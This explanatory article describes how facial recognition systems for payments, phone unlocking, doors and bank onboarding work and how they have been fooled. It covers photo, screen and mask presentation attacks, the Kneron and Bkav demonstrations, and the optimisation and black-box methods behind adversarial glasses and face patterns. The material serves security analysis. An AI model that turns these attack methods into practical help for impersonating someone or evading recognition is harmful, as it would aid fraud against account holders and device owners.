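# How facial recognition payment and security systems have been fooled, and what this shows about model robustness

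## How a face system decides whether to pay or open

A facial recognition system stores an image of a person's face, or a numerical summary of one, and later compares a new image with it to decide whether the two show the same person. Shops use that decision to authorize payments, phone makers to unlock phones, building owners to open doors, and banks to approve new accounts. People have deceived systems used for each of these purposes.

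In September 2017 Ant Financial, an affiliate of the Chinese company Alibaba, launched its Smile to Pay service at a KFC restaurant in Hangzhou. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), a diner orders on a large touchscreen, types in a phone number and faces the camera, and the system compares the scan with the picture on that person's Alipay account. The scan takes one or two seconds, according to Alizila's *Alipay Launches ‘Smile to Pay’ for Commercial Use in China*, Alibaba's own account of the launch. The system performs several separate computations in that time.

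### From the camera to the decision

The system first captures the face. The Hangzhou terminal does this with a 3D camera, which records the shape and colours of what is in front of it. Alipay's later shop terminal, Dragonfly, measures shape with structured light, according to American Banker's *Alipay tweaks facial recognition to combat biometric fraud*. It projects a known pattern and works out depth from the way the pattern bends. Capture can fail for ordinary reasons such as glare. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recalls a row of airport kiosks that would not accept his face. He got through at a corner kiosk, where less light bounced off his shaved head.

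Face detection software then finds the face in the picture, locates landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and shifts and crops the image so that the landmarks fall in standard places. The crop can be small. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the identity checks that banks run over the internet, uses faces of 112 by 112 pixels.

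Liveness detection then checks that a real person is in front of the camera, but not who that person is. Standards call this step presentation attack detection (PAD), and its place in the sequence varies. Ant Financial described its version as an algorithm that blocks photographs and videos by detecting shadows and other features of living faces.

To check identity, a neural network called the matcher turns the cropped face into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many pictures of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Apple used over a billion images to develop the networks in its phones, according to its *Facial matching security*. Developers don't specify what each number should represent. The network learns to use whatever visual patterns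 separate the people in its training pictures, and these may not be the features a human would use.

The customer's reference vector came into being in the same way, at enrolment, when the system stored a first image or vector for later comparison. The matcher now has two vectors, *a* from the camera and *b* from the account, and scores how alike they are. A common score is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

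The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

The operator sets a threshold, and the system accepts any face that scores at least that high. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.40, the genuine customer scores 0.62 and a stranger scores 0.05. The customer's new vector is then about 52 degrees from the stored one and the stranger's is about 87 degrees from it, while the system accepts anything within about 66 degrees. The customer scores well below 1 because light, expression and age have all changed since enrolment, so the threshold has to be low enough to allow for these changes. An impostor also needs only 0.40, so the system can accept them even if they match the stored face much less closely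 than the customer does.

Some systems instead measure the distance between the two vectors and accept the match when it falls *below* a threshold, as *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) describes. For vectors of length one, distance and cosine similarity are interchangeable because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(*a*,*b*).

In the last step, the system combines the results of its checks. Amada and colleagues describe the remote bank check as two functions, one for face verification and one for liveness, and the system accepts only if both are positive. A payment company may also weigh other evidence, so it may not complete a payment even when the face is accepted. One of Alipay's partner firms told the technology outlet Synced that Alipay also considered spending habits and credit data when the phone had only an ordinary camera (*Close Your Eyes and I’ll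 Scan You*, 2019).

### Why the terminal wants a phone number

A pay-with-a-smile system may also ask the customer to type a phone number, so that the terminal can fetch one account and compare the face with that account alone. This is called one-to-one verification. Without the number, the terminal would have to compare the face with everybody enrolled, which is one-to-many search. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, by Grother, Micheals and Phillips, treats verification as a search through a list of length one. A longer list creates more chances for a false match.

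Call the chance that the matcher accepts a different person the false match rate, or FMR, and suppose it is one in a million. Suppose also that a million people have enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a face falsely matches at least one of them is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. The average number of false matches per search is exactly one: roughly 37% of searches produce none, another 37% produce one, and the rest produce several. Aware's *Comparison Scores*, a vendor's technical documentation, gives the same average for a gallery of this size. The formula also appears in the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules by which an industry body certifies biometric products, where it governs how many fingers a user may enrol on one device.

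The true figure is probably below 63%, because false matches are not fully independent. Siblings resemble each other, and some faces sit close to many others in the matcher's vector space. This clustering leaves the average at one false match per search but tends to concentrate the false matches in fewer searches. Not every false match costs someone money, either. If the customer is enrolled, their own account will usually score highest, and the terminal can choose it. The wrong person can be charged when the customer has never enrolled or their own score is poor that day, because the best match on the list then belongs to somebody else.

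An operator could keep the search and raise the threshold. But bringing the chance of a false match down to one in 10,000 per search would require an FMR of about one in ten billion, and a threshold that strict would turn away more of the right people. Asking users to type a phone number is easier, and it brings the risk from a random stranger back to one in a million. It does less against a deliberate thief, who can often find out a phone number, but the thief still has to choose a victim in advance.

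Searching a smaller list produces fewer false matches. A door system that checks each face against 500 employees at an FMR of one in a million would falsely match an outsider about once in 2,000 tries. At an FMR of one in 10,000, which would be respectable for one-to-one use, it would do so nearly 5% of the time. NIST uses separate terms for search errors, false positive identification rate and false negative identification rate, because the same matcher performs so differently in search and one-to-one use.

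### Five error rates

The matcher can be wrong in two directions and so can liveness detection. A fifth rate describes the whole system under attack.

| Rate | Counted over | The error |
|---|---|---|
| FMR, false match rate | Comparisons of different people | The matcher accepts |
| FNMR, false non-match rate | Comparisons of the same person | The matcher rejects |
| APCER, attack presentation classification error rate | Attacks shown to the camera | Liveness detection misses the attack |
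| BPCER, bona fide presentation classification error rate | Genuine users | Liveness detection flags the user as an attack |
| IAPAR, impostor attack presentation accept rate | Impersonation attacks on the complete system | The system accepts |

Each model has its own threshold, and adjusting it reduces one type of error but increases the other. For liveness detection, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) contrasts an automatic border gate with access to a bank account. The gate handles crowds of honest travellers, so its operator will want few false alarms and tolerate more missed attacks. The bank will more likely accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. A quoted APCER (the rate of missed attacks) therefore means little without the BPCER (the rate of false alarms) at the same threshold.

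Some documents use the terms false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) for measures that resemble FMR and FNMR. FMR and FNMR are calculated over single comparisons, while the FIDO Alliance calculates FAR and FRR over whole transactions, in which the user may get more than one try.

Now suppose that someone at the Hangzhou terminal holds up a copy of another customer's face and types in that customer's number. The payment goes through only if liveness detection misses the attack *and* the matcher scores the copy above the threshold. If the two err independently,

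$$\text{IAPAR}=\text{APCER}\times\text{(share of attacks that match)}$$

If, for example, 5% of attacks pass liveness detection (the APCER) and 80% of those also pass matching, 4% of attacks succeed. A clear photograph of the right person will pass matching close to 100% of the time, because the matcher is designed to recognise that person's face. The IAPAR then roughly equals the APCER, and liveness detection is the only defence.

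The simple product is exact only if the two factors are independent. Strictly, the second factor should be the share that match *among the attacks that liveness detection missed*. A finely made mask might be both more lifelike and a better likeness, which would push IAPAR above the simple product. A strange pattern on a pair of glasses might shift the matcher's score but also make the liveness check more likely to reject the attack, which would pull IAPAR below it. In either case, IAPAR cannot exceed the smaller of the two factors in that product, so in the made-up example it could be at most 5%.

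Either model can also reject an honest customer. If BPCER is 1%, FNMR is 2%, and the errors are again independent, just under 3% of genuine attempts fail.

Liveness detection does not protect against a living lookalike. A stranger or a twin who presents their own face is a real person in front of the camera, so only the matcher can reject them.

Repeated tries also raise an attacker's chance of success. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for online identity, recommend an IAPAR below 7%. If a system has liveness detection that meets the requirements, they allow up to ten consecutive failures before a forced delay. Ten independent tries at 7% would succeed at least once about 52% of the time. This shows how a small risk per try can add up, but it isn't a forecast, because real tries with one photograph are far from independent. A photograph that failed twice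 will probably fail again.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

The rates in the table are all averages, so they depend on which attempts testers include. Testers estimate FMR with "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own faces against somebody else's reference. The FIDO Alliance notes that this rate does not measure how well a system resists a dedicated attack. NIST cites the same gap as one reason it permits biometric login only in combination with a physical device that the user possesses.

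Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than one in a million. Because this figure is for a random person, such as a stranger who picks up the phone, it doesn't directly measure the risk from someone who brings a mask of the owner.

A little notation makes the distinction exact. Let *s*(*x*, *r*) be the score of an input *x* against a stored reference *r*, and let *t* be the threshold. Average-case accuracy concerns

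$$\text{FMR}=\Pr_{x\,\sim\,\text{strangers}}\big[s(x,r)\ge t\big]$$

where chance picks the input. An attacker picks the input deliberately, from the set *A* of everything they are able to produce, and succeeds against the matcher if

$$\max_{x\in A}\,s(x,r)\ge t$$

The first quantity can be tiny even when the second condition is easily met. If one input in a billion would get through, a billion random strangers would produce it about once, but an attacker with a method for finding it needs to find it only once. Robustness means making the right decision even on inputs that are unusual or chosen by an adversary, so low error on ordinary faces does not establish it. The size of *A* depends on the attacker's skill and money, and on how much of the system they can access.

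IAPAR comes closer to measuring robustness than FMR does because it counts deliberate attacks. But it is still an average over the attacks that a laboratory thought of and had time to build. A low IAPAR against printed photographs does not show that the system would reject a well-made mask.

### Two aims, and who controls the camera

Evasion, in the broad sense, means deceiving a face system into giving the decision one wants. It includes impersonation, which is being accepted as a particular other person, and concealment, which is avoiding recognition as oneself. Ngan and colleagues use "evasion" for concealment alone. Their example of impersonation is fraudulent access to a bank account, and their example of concealment is someone entering a casino who does not want the cameras to recognise them. Concealment also helps someone enrol a second time under another name.

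An impersonator wants a false match, while a concealer wants a false non-match. *Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) therefore pairs the success rates of the two kinds of attack with the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR), respectively. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and concealment easier. Easier concealment matters little at a payment terminal, where a customer the system fails to recognise simply can't pay by face, but it matters a lot for a watchlist. Successful impersonation generally achieves concealment too, but concealment is easier because any face that scores low enough against the concealer's own reference will do.

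What an attacker can try also depends on who controls the camera, and here the four uses differ more than their similar screens suggest.

The merchant or payment company supplies the hardware at a shop terminal, so it can choose a depth camera, fix it in place and tune the software to it. An attacker can normally control only what is in front of the lens, and often has to do so within sight of staff.

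A **phone with a depth sensor** belongs to the user, but its manufacturer controls the route from sensor to matcher. Apple says its camera projects thousands of infrared dots, builds a depth map and an infrared image, signs the data digitally and sends it to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone's processor where the comparison takes place. According to Synced, WeChat's face payment on Android phones works similarly. The phone compares the face inside a secure area of its processor and sends WeChat a signed result, so WeChat trusts the phone's maker to do the comparison properly. A thief can try to fool the phone in private, but only through the front camera and with a limited number of tries.

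As with the shop terminal, the owner of the premises controls the **door reader**, but the reader may be on an outside wall, with nobody watching and in daylight that changes by the hour. An intruder might also try to reach the cable or network behind it. Many door readers search a list of staff instead of asking for a name, so the chance of a false match grows with the length of the list, as in any one-to-many search.

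The bank has the least control with a **remote banking app**. The applicant supplies the phone or computer, and Amada and colleagues base their threat model on the fact that attackers can use their own devices. Ngan and colleagues point out that software on personal devices cannot readily distinguish a physical camera from a virtual one, which is a program that poses as a camera. The applicant often also supplies the reference image by photographing an identity document, so both images in the comparison come from the person being checked. NIST requires a system that compares faces centrally to authenticate the sensor or device before taking a face image. It also recommends comparing faces on the user's own device where possible, because a central system can be attacked on a larger scale.

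### Where deception can enter

Set against the sequence of a single payment, the openings are these:

- **In front of the camera.** The attacker shows a copy of the right face, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask, or alters their own appearance. This is a presentation attack.
- **In the models' own computation.** An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a model err, here usually a pattern that someone wears or projects onto a face. It often passes through the real camera, so it can be a presentation attack too, but it exploits what the network learned and need not look like the victim to a human.
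- **Between the camera and the software.** In an injection attack, images or video replace the camera's output. The testing standard for liveness detection, ISO/IEC (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device, so a good result under it leaves this route untested.
- **In the stored reference.** If the attacker's face goes into the record under someone else's name, the matcher will later accept the attacker, and its comparison will be correct.
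- **In the user's consent.** The face, the camera and the reference can all be genuine while the owner is unaware or unwilling. NIST warns that a phone can capture a face while its owner is doing something else, and requires a separate action, such as pressing a button, to establish intent.

An intruder could also change the threshold or forge the payment approval sent to the till. The FIDO Alliance, following an ISO standard on biometric security, leaves most such attacks to general IT security, since they would work just as well on a password system.

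## Photographs, screens and masks that copy the right face

The simplest way to impersonate someone is to show the camera a copy of their face. The matcher correctly identifies the image as resembling the enrolled person, but the system fails because it does not detect that the person is absent.

In October 2019, a science club of fourth-graders in Jiaxing, in eastern China, told a local television programme that they could open facial-recognition parcel lockers with a printed photograph of the recipient. The lockers belonged to Hive Box, a company that handled about 5% of China's parcel deliveries. According to Sixth Tone's *Facial-Recognition Smart Lockers Hacked by Fourth-Graders*, the programme's host tried it himself and succeeded almost every time, failing only when he didn't hold the photograph steady. Hive Box said the next day that it had suspended the feature, which was still in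 beta testing.

Song (2019), in *Hive Box stings users with buggy machines*, explains that the pupils had used pictures of their parents and that the locker's camera recorded only a flat image. A parent and a photograph of that parent therefore gave the software nearly the same input. If the locker had any liveness detection, it failed to detect the printed photographs. In January 2019, China's market regulator found that photographs could also open 15% of leading smart locks with face recognition, according to Sixth Tone.

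### What a copy reproduces, and which cameras notice

A printed photograph reproduces the colours of a face as one camera recorded them at one moment. It is flat and still, and its lighting is fixed, so a shadow beside the nose stays in the same place wherever the lamp above the terminal is.

A screen replay shows the face on a phone or tablet. A face in a video can blink and turn, so a check that only waits for a blink won't stop this attack. But the screen is flat and gives off its own light instead of reflecting the light in the room.

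A mask also copies the shape of the face. When someone wears it, it moves like a head, and the wearer's real eyes may show through the openings. Its texture and the way it reflects light tend to differ from those of real skin, and a rigid mask also tends to lack the small skin movements that occur when the wearer speaks.

| Copy | Colour camera | Depth sensor | Near-infrared camera |
|---|---|---|---|
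| Printed photograph | Sees a face, with small defects | Sees a flat or smoothly bent sheet | Often sees a difference between ink and skin |
| Screen replay | Sees a moving face, with small defects | Sees a flat sheet | Usually sees a dark screen |
| Mask | Sees a face, with small defects | Sees the shape of a face | May see a difference, depending on the material |

The small defects in the colour image include print dots, paper edges and the rippling pattern that appears when a camera films a screen. Developers can train software to detect them, but an attacker can reduce them by using a better print or holding the picture more steadily.

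Near-infrared light lies just beyond visible red, and a device that uses it normally has its own lamp. Two materials that look the same colour to the eye can reflect this light quite differently, so ink or plastic may no longer resemble skin. Phone screens give off very little near-infrared light, so a face shown on one tends to disappear. Neither effect guarantees that the system will detect a fake. Some materials reflect infrared much as skin does, and an attacker who knows that the camera uses infrared can choose them.

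### Measuring depth with light

Structured light, which Face ID and Alipay's Dragonfly terminal both use, requires a projector and a camera a short distance apart. Because the camera views the projected pattern from a slightly different position, it sees each dot shifted sideways, and the shift is larger for nearer surfaces. If *b* is the gap between projector and camera, *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels and *d* is the shift in pixels, the distance to the surface is

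$$z=\frac{f\,b}{d}$$

Suppose a hypothetical sensor has a 25 mm gap between its dot projector and camera, and a focal length of 600 pixels. A cheek 300 mm away shifts its dot by 50 pixels. The tip of the nose, 25 mm closer, shifts its dot by about 54.5 pixels, and the software uses the 4.5-pixel difference to calculate the nose's depth relative to the cheek. A flat photograph facing the sensor at 300 mm shifts every dot by 50 pixels. Tilting the photograph produces an even slope and bending it produces a smooth curve, but neither reproduces the depth of a nose between two eye sockets.

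A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to reach the face and return. With *c* for the speed of light and *t* for the round trip,

$$z=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Light from the nose in this example returns about 0.17 nanoseconds before light from the cheek. Such a short gap is hard to time directly, so many sensors send out light that brightens and dims very rapidly and measure how far the returning wave lags behind the outgoing one. At 100 million cycles per second, the 25 mm difference in depth between cheek and nose changes the lag by 6 degrees out of the 360 in a full cycle.

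Both methods produce a map of distances, and a well-shaped mask can produce the same map as a face. A depth sensor therefore protects well against paper and screens but poorly against masks. Apple's *Biometric security* describes two precautions in Face ID besides the depth map and infrared image. Each device projects its own random pattern, and the camera randomises the order in which it captures images and depth maps. Both precautions make it harder to prepare a deception for one phone and reuse it on another.

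Depth also makes the matcher harder to fool. Face ID compares depth with the enrolled data, and Apple points out that a flat picture contains no depth information. A photograph can therefore fail at the matcher as well as at liveness detection. On a phone with an ordinary camera, though, the same photograph supplies nearly everything the matcher uses.

### Phones that open to a photograph

The British consumer organisation Which? has tested face unlock on 208 phone models since October 2022, and printed photographs unlocked 133 of them (64%), its smartphone expert Adam Speight reported in 2026. The share of models fooled was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. In an early round, the testers used an office printer, plain paper and pictures of no particularly high resolution, according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

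TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar result from the Dutch consumers' association. A photograph unlocked 69% of the phones (92 of 133) that the association had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale, up from 43% three years earlier.

These percentages count models, so they don't give the share of phones in use that a photograph would unlock. A rise from one year to the next might also come from a different mix of models rather than worse software. Cheaper phones made up most of the failures in the early British tests, but price doesn't reliably predict whether a particular phone will fail. The Dutch failures included an Oppo at €1,300 and Samsung's S25 Ultra at €1,250.

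Google's recent phones show that a phone can resist a photograph without a depth sensor. Speight rates the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 as secure enough for banking and payments although they use 2D recognition, and attributes this to Google's machine learning. In the Dutch tests, Apple and Google were the only makers whose phones all had safe face unlocking. An ordinary camera can evidently record enough information for the right software to detect a printed photograph. These results don't show how well the same phones would resist a good mask.

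Speight says that most British banking apps and Google Wallet detect the less secure face systems and don't rely on them. A thief who fools the phone could still read private messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords. Motorola, many of whose models failed in both countries, told Which? that its face unlock is mainly for convenience and that the phone requires a code after a restart or four idle hours. OnePlus pointed to a notice that users must read before they switch the feature on. Which? found those warnings inadequate, and the Dutch association's director wants manufacturers to offer good face recognition or none.

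### Kneron's tests in shops and stations

Payment companies had promised better security than this. In September 2019, after a face-swapping app had alarmed Chinese users, Alipay said that with current technology no photograph, however realistic, could trick its face payments. *Alipay responds to risks of facial recognition payment* (Zhu, 2019) also reports that the company promised to repay any victim in full. WeChat told Song in October that its payments used 3D depth sensing, and that tests had shown it could resist videos, paper and masks.

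In December Kneron, an AI company in San Diego, announced that its team had used high-quality 3D masks to make purchases on Alipay and WeChat terminals in shops in Asia. The fullest early account is *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019). At Schiphol, the main Dutch airport, the team fooled a self-boarding terminal with a photograph on a phone screen. The team said the same method also got it into Chinese rail stations where passengers pay their fare by face. Kneron's attempts failed against Apple's iPhone X and Huawei's system, according to *Paper Masks Are Fooling Facial Recognition Software* (Holmes, 2020).

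Kneron filmed the tests but did not allow the video to be published. Peters (2019), who watched it for the news site The Verge and described it in *Researchers fooled Chinese facial recognition terminals with just a mask*, found it fairly convincing. It shows one man wearing a mask of *his own* face to make purchases at the two kinds of payment terminal, then to pass a station turnstile after inserting his own identity card. Peters couldn't tell whether the mask had worked on every attempt. The success rate is therefore unknown, and one purchase in two tries would be a very different finding from one in 200.

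If the terminal accepted the mask as a live customer, its liveness detection failed, no matter who was wearing it. But the test was easier than a theft because the mask showed the tester's own face. The mask maker had a willing model, and the wearer had a head of the right proportions, perhaps with the right eyes showing. A thief would need a mask of somebody who hadn't agreed to sit for one, and would have to wear it on a differently shaped head. The thief would also need the victim's phone number at the shop, or their identity card at the station.

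The masks came from specialist makers in Japan, and Kneron itself thought widespread fraud was unlikely, though it saw a risk to rich or famous people. Holmes reports that guards had given permission for the tests at security checkpoints. Those tests therefore don't show whether a guard would have stepped in.

The published accounts also conflict. Holmes describes a printed mask of a different person's face and places the Schiphol test at passport control. Peters and Roberts say the mask used in the shops showed the tester's own face, and that the Schiphol test used a phone screen at a boarding terminal. Their versions seem more reliable because Peters saw the video and Roberts reported directly on the tests. The location matters because deceiving passport control would be more serious than deceiving a boarding gate.

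It is also unclear what kind of camera the masks defeated. Kneron told Peters that Apple and Huawei use structured light, while the systems it deceived had single colour cameras. But EqualOcean's *3D Printed Masks are Fooling Facial Recognition on Alipay and WeChat Pay* states that both payment companies use 3D recognition, which agrees with WeChat's description and with Alipay's account of its Dragonfly terminal. Perhaps Kneron found simpler terminals, or perhaps the terminals did measure depth and the masks had the right shape. It would help to know whether Kneron also tried a photograph in the shops, because if a photograph failed where a mask succeeded, the terminals were probably checking more than colour.

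Kneron had a reason to publicise other systems' failures, since it sells its own face recognition. It told Peters that its own components had withstood the tests, and Holmes notes that it announced $73 million of new funding in the month after the story spread. The investors included Alibaba, an affiliate of Alipay. Kneron still sells in this market, and Biometric Update's *Kneron's access control biometrics pass Fime performance and PAD assessments* describes its software for door locks.

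Alipay said it had asked Kneron for details, and that Kneron had taken the video down without supplying any. WeChat said it used several technologies against photographs, videos and masks. Both promised full compensation for unauthorised face payments, according to EqualOcean. In that report, neither company denies outright that the purchases took place. Most likely, some terminals did accept a mask at least once, which is enough to undercut WeChat's assurance about masks. Alipay's September assurance was about photographs, and Kneron reported no photograph that worked on a payment terminal. The tests also can't rank the products, because there is no count of attempts for either the systems that were fooled or those that resisted.

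### Masks and model heads against the iPhone X

Bkav (2017), a Vietnamese security firm, claimed within days of the iPhone X going on sale that it had fooled the phone's Face ID with a mask costing about $150. Reuters reporters then watched Ngo Tuan Anh, a Bkav vice president, unlock the phone several times, first with his face and then with the mask. But according to Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017), he declined to enrol his face again and repeat the test, saying that adjusting the mask could take up to nine hours.

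A fresh enrolment mattered because Face ID updates its stored face data when a face nearly matches and the user then enters the passcode. If Bkav had often shown the phone the mask and then entered the passcode, these updates could in principle have corrupted the stored data until the phone accepted the mask, even if it was a poor copy of the face. Bkav replied that it had never entered the passcode while developing the mask. It also said that the phone rejected the mask from other angles, whereas a phone trained on the mask would have accepted it. Schneier (2017), in *Apple FaceID Hacked*, noted that nobody had independently confirmed the result but had no doubt that it was true.

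Bkav answered the objection more directly on 27 November with a new mask that cost about $200. This time the video shows the owner's face being enrolled and the mask unlocking the phone immediately afterwards. TechSpot's *Face ID tricked by mask, again* reports that the setting requiring the user to look at the phone was on. This is much better evidence than the original demonstration, but it is still one company's video, and Bkav also makes phones. The video also doesn't show how many attempts came before the successful one, and a thief gets only five before the phone asks for the passcode. When asked about that limit after its original mask, Bkav said it was proving a principle, not staging a realistic theft.

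Bkav named the new mask the "artificial twin" because Face ID can also unlock for an owner's identical twin. A living twin only has to pass the matcher, but a mask also has to pass a separate neural network that Apple trained to detect spoofing. If the film is accurate, the mask passed both.

Most people who tried to repeat this kind of result failed. In 2018 the Forbes reporter Thomas Brewster commissioned a 3D-printed model of his own head and tried it on four Android phones and an iPhone X. It unlocked all of them except the iPhone, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). A model head has real depth, so the depth map alone probably didn't stop it; the infrared image or the anti-spoofing network may have. Kneron's failure with the iPhone X doesn't contradict Bkav's result, because Bkav had spent about a week developing a mask specifically for Face ID.

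Masks have become easier to buy. Kneron went to specialists in Japan for its masks in 2019. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) presents a dataset that simulates attacks on smartphone face recognition, made with 28 masks ordered from a seller on Etsy. A mask that anyone can order won't necessarily unlock a given phone, but Kneron's reassurance that few people could get one is now less convincing.

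### Whether a more accurate matcher helps

A more accurate face matcher will not necessarily reject a mask that fools a less accurate one. Much of a matcher's accuracy comes from ignoring differences between images of the same person, such as those caused by bad light, poor focus or three years of ageing. A copy differs from the real face in some of the same ways, with shifted colours, lost detail and odd shading, so a network trained to ignore such changes will tend to ignore them in a copy too.

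*Deeply Vulnerable* (Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel, 2017) found that matchers built on deep neural networks gave real faces and copies similar scores. Their vulnerability to attacks using these copies was consistently above 90% and often above 98%. Earlier work had suggested that vulnerability tends to rise with accuracy.

*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews past experiments that support the same conclusion. Most matchers accepted more than 90% of prints and replays and more than 78% of 3D masks. One older method, which tries to correct for the way a person's pictures vary between sessions, accepted only 65.7% of masks in one experiment. But it rejected a large share of genuine users in another, so its resistance was probably due partly to being worse at recognising anybody.

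A better matcher can still help against a poor likeness. Custom silicone masks don't always match well, even though those in Idiap Research Institute's *Custom Silicone Mask Attack Dataset* (2018) cost about $4,000 each. Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019), in *Custom silicone Face Masks*, tested masks of eight people on commercial systems. According to Ibsen and colleagues' summary, at most 28.2% of the attacks succeeded at a threshold that lets in one stranger in 1,000, and none succeeded at a threshold that lets in one in 10,000. Eight masks are too few to establish that the true rate is zero, but it makes sense that a stricter threshold stopped more attacks, because many of the masks scored higher than strangers but lower than the people they copied.

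In an invented example that combines the two effects, an old matcher scores the customer at 0.62, a photograph of them at 0.58 and a mediocre mask at 0.45, so all three pass a threshold of 0.40. A better matcher scores the customer at 0.80 and the photograph at 0.77, but leaves the mask at 0.45. The operator can now raise the threshold to 0.55 without turning customers away. The mask then fails, but the photograph passes by 0.22 instead of 0.18. A more accurate matcher therefore helps against copies that get the face slightly wrong, but it doesn't help against accurate copies and can make them more likely to pass.

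Improving the matcher can't remove this limit. If a copy and the customer produce the same image at the sensor, they get the same score, and any threshold that rejects the copy also rejects the customer. Real copies always differ from the customer's face somewhere, such as in visible print dots or a depth map with no nose. But these differences carry no information about whose face it is, so training a network only to identify people does little to make it detect such differences. A system needs another model or sensor to detect them.

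Attacks using printed T-shirts show that a liveness check has to confirm that the face being matched is the live one. Ibsen and colleagues had eight people wear 100 shirts printed with computer-generated faces in front of a camera. They report that two face recognition systems accepted about 99% of these attacks when the software compared the shirt's face instead of the wearer's. The wearer usually had to hide their own face for that to happen, because in an ordinary pose the detection software found both faces. Since the wearer is a live person, a check that looks for one anywhere in the picture will find one.

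## Glasses, stickers and light that make the matcher err

A photograph or a mask fools a matcher by looking like the victim, but an adversarial example doesn't have to. Someone wearing patterned glasses may still look like themselves to other people, yet score above the threshold against another person's stored face. Someone who wants to avoid recognition can wear a different pattern that lowers the score against their own stored face below the threshold, even though their friends would still recognize them.

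### A pattern found by calculation

Developers train a matcher by calculating how a small change in each of the network's internal weights would affect its scores, then adjusting the weights to make the scores more accurate. An attacker who has the network can keep the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the picture to find out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the match score with the target. By making many such small changes to a plain pair of glasses frames in the picture, the attacker produces an adversarial pattern.

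Let *x* be a picture of the wearer, *p* the pattern, *r* the target's stored reference and *s* the matcher's score. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\,s\big(T(M\odot p+(1-M)\odot x),\ r\big)\Big]$$

*M* is a map of the picture, with 1 where the glasses or sticker will be and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The inner brackets therefore give the wearer's face with the pattern covering one region. *T* is a change that affects the image before it reaches the matcher, such as a turn of the head or dimmer light, and 𝔼 averages the score over many such changes. Without the average, the search tends to find a pattern that works in one picture but fails when the wearer moves. For concealment, *r* is the wearer's own reference, and the attacker minimises the score instead of maximising it.

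A pattern can have a higher average score than another and still succeed less often. With a threshold of 0.40, a pattern that always scores 0.39 never passes, while one that scores 0.60 half the time and 0.10 the other half passes half the time, even though its average is only 0.35.

A small area of a picture can have a large effect because many small changes can add up. *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 paper by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, described printed eyeglass frames that covered about 6.5% of the face picture. The picture had 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the frames controlled about 9,800 numbers. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score were a weighted sum of those numbers with weights of equal size. Random changes would mostly cancel out, and their typical total would be about the square root of 9,800, or 99 times the effect of one change. If every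 change pushed the score the right way, the total would be 9,800 times that effect, so a calculated pattern would do about 99 times as much as a random one of the same strength. Real networks are more complicated, but later research that Sharif and colleagues cite attributes their errors to a similar build-up of small changes inside each unit of the network.

### Access to the model, and transfer

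With *white-box* access, the attacker has the network itself and can calculate directly which changes to make. An attacker with *black-box* access can only submit pictures and see the results, but if the service returns a score, they can try many small changes and keep those that help. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 such queries to design a forehead patch. At ten requests a second, which they give as the default limit on one paid commercial service, the search would take about 17 minutes.

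A payment terminal or phone normally shows only whether it accepted the face, and a phone asks for the passcode after a few failures. An attacker therefore usually has to design the pattern on their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Transfer can work because matchers trained for the same task on similar pictures rely on some of the same visual features.

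In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether stripes and chevrons that people could paint on their faces for concealment would fool matchers other than the one they were designed on. In digital tests, a chevron pattern designed on a version of FaceNet, an older open matcher, cut that model's accuracy to 0.6%. It also cut the accuracy of TransFace, a newer matcher with a different architecture, to 36.4%. The best chevron pattern designed on TransFace itself cut its accuracy only to 46.6%, while stripes designed on a third model left it at 95.8%. An attacker with no access to the target matcher therefore can't easily predict how well a pattern will work against it.

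Impersonation generally transfers to other networks less well than concealment. This may be because impersonation requires moving a vector in a specific direction. In the earlier invented example, the customer was 52 degrees from the stored vector and the stranger 87, with the limit at 66. The customer can hide by shifting their vector at least 14 degrees in any of many directions. The stranger has to shift theirs at least 21 degrees towards the stored vector, which a different network may place in a different direction relative to the stranger's own.

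### What survives printing and lighting

When Sharif and colleagues could alter every pixel of a face in a digital file, they fooled the matcher every time with changes that a person would probably not notice. The average change was 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, more than 13 times as large, so the attack would not have survived printing. This is why physical attacks use bold patterns on glasses or stickers instead of invisible changes to the whole face. The designer also has to favour smooth areas and colours that a printer can reproduce.

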